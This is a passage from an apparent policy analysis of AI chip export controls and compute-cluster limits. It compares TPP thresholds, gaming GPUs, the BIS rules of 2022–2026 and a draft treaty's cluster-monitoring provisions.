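| Best chip, 8-bit score | 12,100 | None | A100, H20, L20 |
| 60-class gaming card | 7,200 | None | A100, H20, L20 |
| Training efficiency | About 90 | All three | None |

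In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo argues that fixed definitions of "advanced" technology soon stop matching the industry, and recommends reviewing them regularly with advice from a standing panel of technical experts. Since 2022 the government has mostly reacted to Nvidia's redesigned chips. Scheduled reviews would at least make changes more predictable.

But setting a date does not establish what the new number should achieve. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) testified for Congress's audit agency that the government had never clearly explained which security interests its computer limits protected. The government had raised the limits because it considered the computers too widely available to control, and it relied on manufacturers' forecasts rather than actual sales. Hoydysh, for example, urged another increase because Intel's Itanium processor would soon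 be common in business computers, but Intel did not release the Itanium until mid-2001, and it sold poorly.

Reviews can also be slow or incomplete. Hoydysh reported that the House had voted 415 to 8 to cut the six-month wait to 60 days, and by 2006 the shorter period was law. The 2006 rule removed an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS that officials had repeatedly overlooked. The exemption had had no effect since 1998, when the main control level rose to 2,000 MTOPS.

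Triolo favors a sliding scale that would control only chips near the leading edge. He suggests setting the threshold at Rubin or Feynman, the Nvidia generations after the B300's. Such a rule would keep foreign buyers roughly the same distance behind over time, and it would exempt every gaming card in the table.

It would also remove controls on chips that are as useful as they were when the government first controlled them. An H100 does not become worse at training because Nvidia sells a B300, and better software makes the H100 more capable. The result also depends on how the regulator scores the best chip, since the threshold rises to 18,200 and exempts the H100 if the regulator uses the B300's 4-bit score, but is 12,100 and keeps the H100 controlled if it uses the 8-bit score.

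A threshold could instead follow the cards that most players own, using sales figures or surveys of players' computers. This would protect ordinary players directly, and the threshold would rise slowly if 60-class cards continued to improve by 7 percent a year. Detailed proposals for such a rule are hard to find, although the computer limits of the 1990s followed mass-market processors in a similar way.

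The main weakness is that Nvidia would influence its own limit. The company dominates the market for desktop GPUs, so by adding matrix units to its cheaper cards, it could raise the threshold for its data center chips. Using the average score over several years would slow this but not prevent it. A regulator could also apply the moving threshold only to gaming cards, but would then need another test to decide which cards qualify.

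A threshold that fell as better algorithms made training more efficient would come closest to limiting what buyers can do with their hardware. In the table, it falls below the score of every Nvidia gaming card with matrix units. After only 21 months, it would have been about 890, low enough to cover the RTX 4060.

Such a rule would soon restrict ordinary computers but would not affect the cards already in players' homes. The government would also have to measure algorithmic progress, which differs between tasks and depends partly on methods that companies keep secret. Two experts could propose very different thresholds from the same evidence, whereas anyone can check a chip's TPP against a data sheet.

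Officials faced the same conflict in the 1990s. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments recommended upper and lower limits that accounted for both important military uses and the difficulty of controlling common technology. A single threshold can satisfy both concerns only if the computers that matter for security are faster than those in general use, which was no longer true by 1999. Johnson notes that in a report to Congress that year, the president acknowledged that the computers he proposed to remove from export controls had military uses, including radar and the design of advanced aircraft. The government removed the controls anyway because it thought it could no longer control these computers.

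The government already can't use a threshold on total processing performance (TPP) alone to control the A100 and spare the RTX 5090, because the gaming card has the higher score. It has to control the RTX 5090 too, leave the A100 uncontrolled, or add a metric on which the two products are still far apart, such as interconnect speed.

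## Limits on total computing power instead of on each card

Instead of restricting individual cards, a government could limit the total computing power that one buyer, building or training run can use. The legal status of an RTX 5090 would then depend on how many other cards it is used with. A gamer with one card is far below every limit that governments or researchers have proposed, so it would no longer matter that the card scores higher than an A100. But officials would still have to find the cards and decide how much each one adds to a total.

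### H100-equivalents

Regulators usually write these limits in total processing performance (TPP), and researchers often convert them into H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, defines one H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The TPP figure is 989 multiplied by 16, the number of bits.

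The two definitions agree for an H100 but not for every chip. A B300 equals 3.8 H100s by its highest TPP, which comes from 4-bit arithmetic, but only 2.5 by 16-bit speed. An RTX 5090 equals 0.42 H100s by TPP. By 16-bit speed it also equals 0.42 if the chip keeps its running totals in 16 bits, but 0.21 if it keeps them in 32 bits, as training usually requires. The draft's definition does not specify which to use, so an inspector and an owner could differ by a factor of two when counting the same gaming cards in H100 equivalents.

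### Totals in US export rules

US rules have limited total computing power since 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of many chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. The speed threshold that defines a supercomputer applies to the whole system, so gaming cards count toward it. About 1,900 RTX 5090s would reach the threshold, as would about 3,600 RTX 5080s, which 3A090 does not control.

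The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and capped the total that most countries could import. Small orders were exempt. A buyer outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, the equivalent of 1,700 H100s. The White House expected this exemption to cover most orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

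Because the allowance limited purchases per year, a buyer could have accumulated 5,100 H100s in three years. Buyers also had a reason to choose chips with strengths that TPP doesn't measure. For example, an H200 uses as much of the allowance as an H100 but has 76 percent more memory. Neither possibility was tested in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

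In March 2026, press reports described a draft replacement that also sorted exports by size, with a first tier for fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips. The government withdrew the draft. A limit on the number of chips is easy to understand but imprecise. If each GB300 counts as one B300, the tier ended at about 60 million TPP, or 3,800 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two B300s and a general-purpose processor, and 1,000 of those would have twice as much computing power. Applying the limit to other products, including gaming cards, would also require a conversion rate.

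### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule mostly regulates the hardware. An exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a license.

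Sources disagree about what counts toward the total. According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, it includes every AI chip in the facility. Wiley and Morrison Foerster tie the limit to the computing power that the restricted customers receive. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and rents 500 to a Chinese company. The facility has 158 million TPP, far over the limit, but the Chinese company gets only 7.9 million. The law firms' interpretation fits better with the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, which describes data centers that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to such companies.

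Whether a gaming card counts toward the total seems to depend on 3A090. Morrison Foerster lists the covered products as those in 3A090 (except memory sold separately), those in the matching entry for computers, and related items such as 5A992.z. Because 5A992.z covers mass-market products with encryption that reach the same performance limits, a product sold in shops can qualify. The RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 both exceed 4,800 TPP, so they would count. Reaching 12 million TPP would take about 1,790 RTX 5090s or 2,270 RTX 4090s.

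The limit on total computing power apparently counts only cards that 3A090 covers, so it has the same errors as the limit on single chips. A data center in Malaysia could rent 10,000 RTX 5080s to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP would be 36 million, three times the limit, but the official total would be zero as long as the cards counted as gaming products. The official total would also be zero for 10,000 H20s, which have a combined TPP of about 24 million, because each H20 is just below the entry's lowest applicable tier.

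The rule applies only to data centers, so it doesn't affect ordinary players. It might affect companies that run games in the cloud, because the only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks posts or products to show people. A Chinese game company that rents enough RTX 5090s abroad to stream games to its customers would apparently fall under the rule, even if nobody used the cards to train a model.

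The limit also leaves room for large training runs, because TPP measures how fast the chips are and not how long they run. With the H100s allowed under the limit, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months without anyone needing a license. The company could also try to rent from several data centers at once. BIS adds up the TPP of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether two unrelated data centers become linked when a customer uses both for one training run and only occasionally exchanges updates between them.

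### The cluster limit in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits because they want to stop the development of AI that is smarter than humans at everything. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also require owners to place any "covered chip cluster" under monitoring. The treaty defines such a cluster as a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory.

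| Limit | TPP | H100s | RTX 5090s with the same TPP | What officials would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft, first tier | about 60 million | 3,800 | 9,000 | GB300 chips |
| Diffusion rule, small orders | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4,000 | One buyer's imports in a year |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million | 760 | 1,800 | Computing power for restricted customers |
| Draft treaty | 253,184 | 16 | 38 | Chips in one place or network |

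The draft defines AI chips loosely, naming GPUs as an example and leaving the details to an annex. It also requires that the chips be made with a process of 28 nanometers or better, but gaming cards have met that requirement since about 2012, so the definition does little to exclude them. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor a cluster if its total computing power is over the limit and its owner could configure the chips to train or run AI models.

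Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate computers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips work together on the same task. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because home internet connections are slower. They set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly because few private individuals own that much computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

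Converting the limit into RTX 5090s takes a few steps.

1. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 16 × 15,824 = 253,184.
2. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, and 253,184 ÷ 6,704 is about 38 cards.
3. By 16-bit speed, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations per second. (This matches the TPP of one H100 only because both calculations multiply 989 by 16.)
4. With 32-bit totals, an RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 15,824 ÷ 210 is about 75 cards.
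5. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB of memory, the same as 40 RTX 5090s.

The measured training speeds are closer to the lower number and would make 16 H100s equal to about 32 cards, though these measurements come from much smaller models. The half-speed limit behind the higher number also may not last. In October 2026, TechPowerUp reported that hobbyists had raised the computing speed of the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series by up to a factor of two. If they did it by removing the half-speed limit, a modified RTX 4090 would count the same by either method.

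The next table shows how many of each test chip an owner could keep in one place under each measure without monitoring. The lowest number in each row is the real limit, because exceeding either the computing limit or the memory limit triggers monitoring.

| Product | By TPP | By 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| H200 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
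| A100 (80 GB version) | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 106 | 13 |
| L20 | 132 | 132 | 26 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 31 | 31 | 13 |
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 75 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | 47 | 95 | 53 |
| RTX 5080 | 70 | 140 | 80 |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra, 512 GB) | about 280 | – | 2 |

The memory limit makes the choice between 38 and 75 cards less important, since an owner with 41 RTX 5090s would exceed it anyway. It also corrects the two most persistent errors of US export rules by requiring monitoring of even small groups of H20s and L20s. Scher and colleagues included memory mainly to prevent illegal training across many separate clusters. With DiLoCo, each cluster has to hold the whole model. The 1,280 GB limit is enough for the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model, so clusters just below it could not easily train a larger one this way.

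The memory limit also covers some harmless computers. If Apple's shared memory counts, three large Mac Studios in one office would exceed the limit, although together they have less TPP than one RTX 5080. The Mac Studios cost less than $30,000 in 2025, and 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000 at their launch price. Many more people could therefore afford to exceed the limit with consumer hardware than with H100s.

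Some collections of gaming cards would also exceed the memory limit. An internet café with 107 PCs would do so if each had an RTX 5070, as would a shop with 41 RTX 5090s in its storeroom. The draft counts chips in the same place however they are connected. A treaty could instead exempt such places, for instance by counting only cards with fast links between them, but inspectors would then have to check periodically that an exempt café had not been turned into an AI computing site.

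Small research projects would also need permission. The 96 RTX 5090s that trained Puro-2B add up to about 41 H100-equivalents by TPP, and the run took about 1.7 × 10²² operations, so both the cluster and the run would have been above the treaty's limits for monitoring. With its original 24 cards, the team would still have needed approval for the run, but the cluster would not have needed monitoring.

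Someone with a cluster just below the limit could still break the rules on training, but only slowly. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit therefore does little to prevent unapproved medium-sized runs, though a single small cluster is poorly suited to a banned run.

### Finding the cards

A group would need about 600 RTX 5090s to perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, at the speed the cards reached in the Puro-2B run. The cards would cost about $1.2 million at the launch price and draw about 350 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Training a larger model would slow the cards down, so the group might need two or three times as many. Even then, the cluster would fit in a small warehouse and be hard to spot from its electricity use alone.

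For data center chips, Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Sales records are useful because a few companies make the chips and most go to large customers. The same few companies make the chips in gaming cards, so a treaty authority could count how many leave the factory. But distributors and shops then sell the cards to millions of people, who can resell them for cash. The authority could require shops to report anyone who buys dozens of cards, but a determined buyer could buy from many shops under different names.

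Cards that people already own are an even harder problem. A million privately owned RTX 4090s equal about 330,000 H100s by TPP, and nobody has a register of their owners. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only newly made AI chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Both arguments also apply to gaming cards, which the treaty would leave legally unmonitored in homes. Anyone could buy them up and assemble them into an illegal cluster.

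Hidden gaming cards matter more when the limit is lower. A treaty aimed at leading models could accept some of them, because a competitive cluster would need more than a million cards and thousands of people would know about it. Perhaps a dozen people would have to keep a 600-card cluster secret. The draft also counts chips that work together over slow connections, so volunteers who train a model over the internet would break the rules if their combined hardware exceeded the limit and they ran it without monitoring. The public training runs so far have been easy to find because their organizers advertised for participants. A secret run would look like encrypted traffic between ordinary homes and offices.

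An export rule is less likely than a treaty to enforce a limit on total computing power. BIS could let individuals in China buy any gaming card, including the full RTX 5090, and require a license only for bulk orders. But a company could then buy up the cards in Chinese shops, where BIS has no inspectors. A limit on each card at least applies before the card is exported. Limits on totals work better for the data centers in the November rule, whose operators know their customers and need American chips for their next expansion.

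Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third each year, so the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. The treaty's limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.8 after two years, or about four RTX 5090s, and to 0.2 after four years, less than half of one card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Partly for this reason, they propose restricting research on AI algorithms as well as hardware. Without restrictions on research, their limit would leave gamers unmonitored for only about three years.
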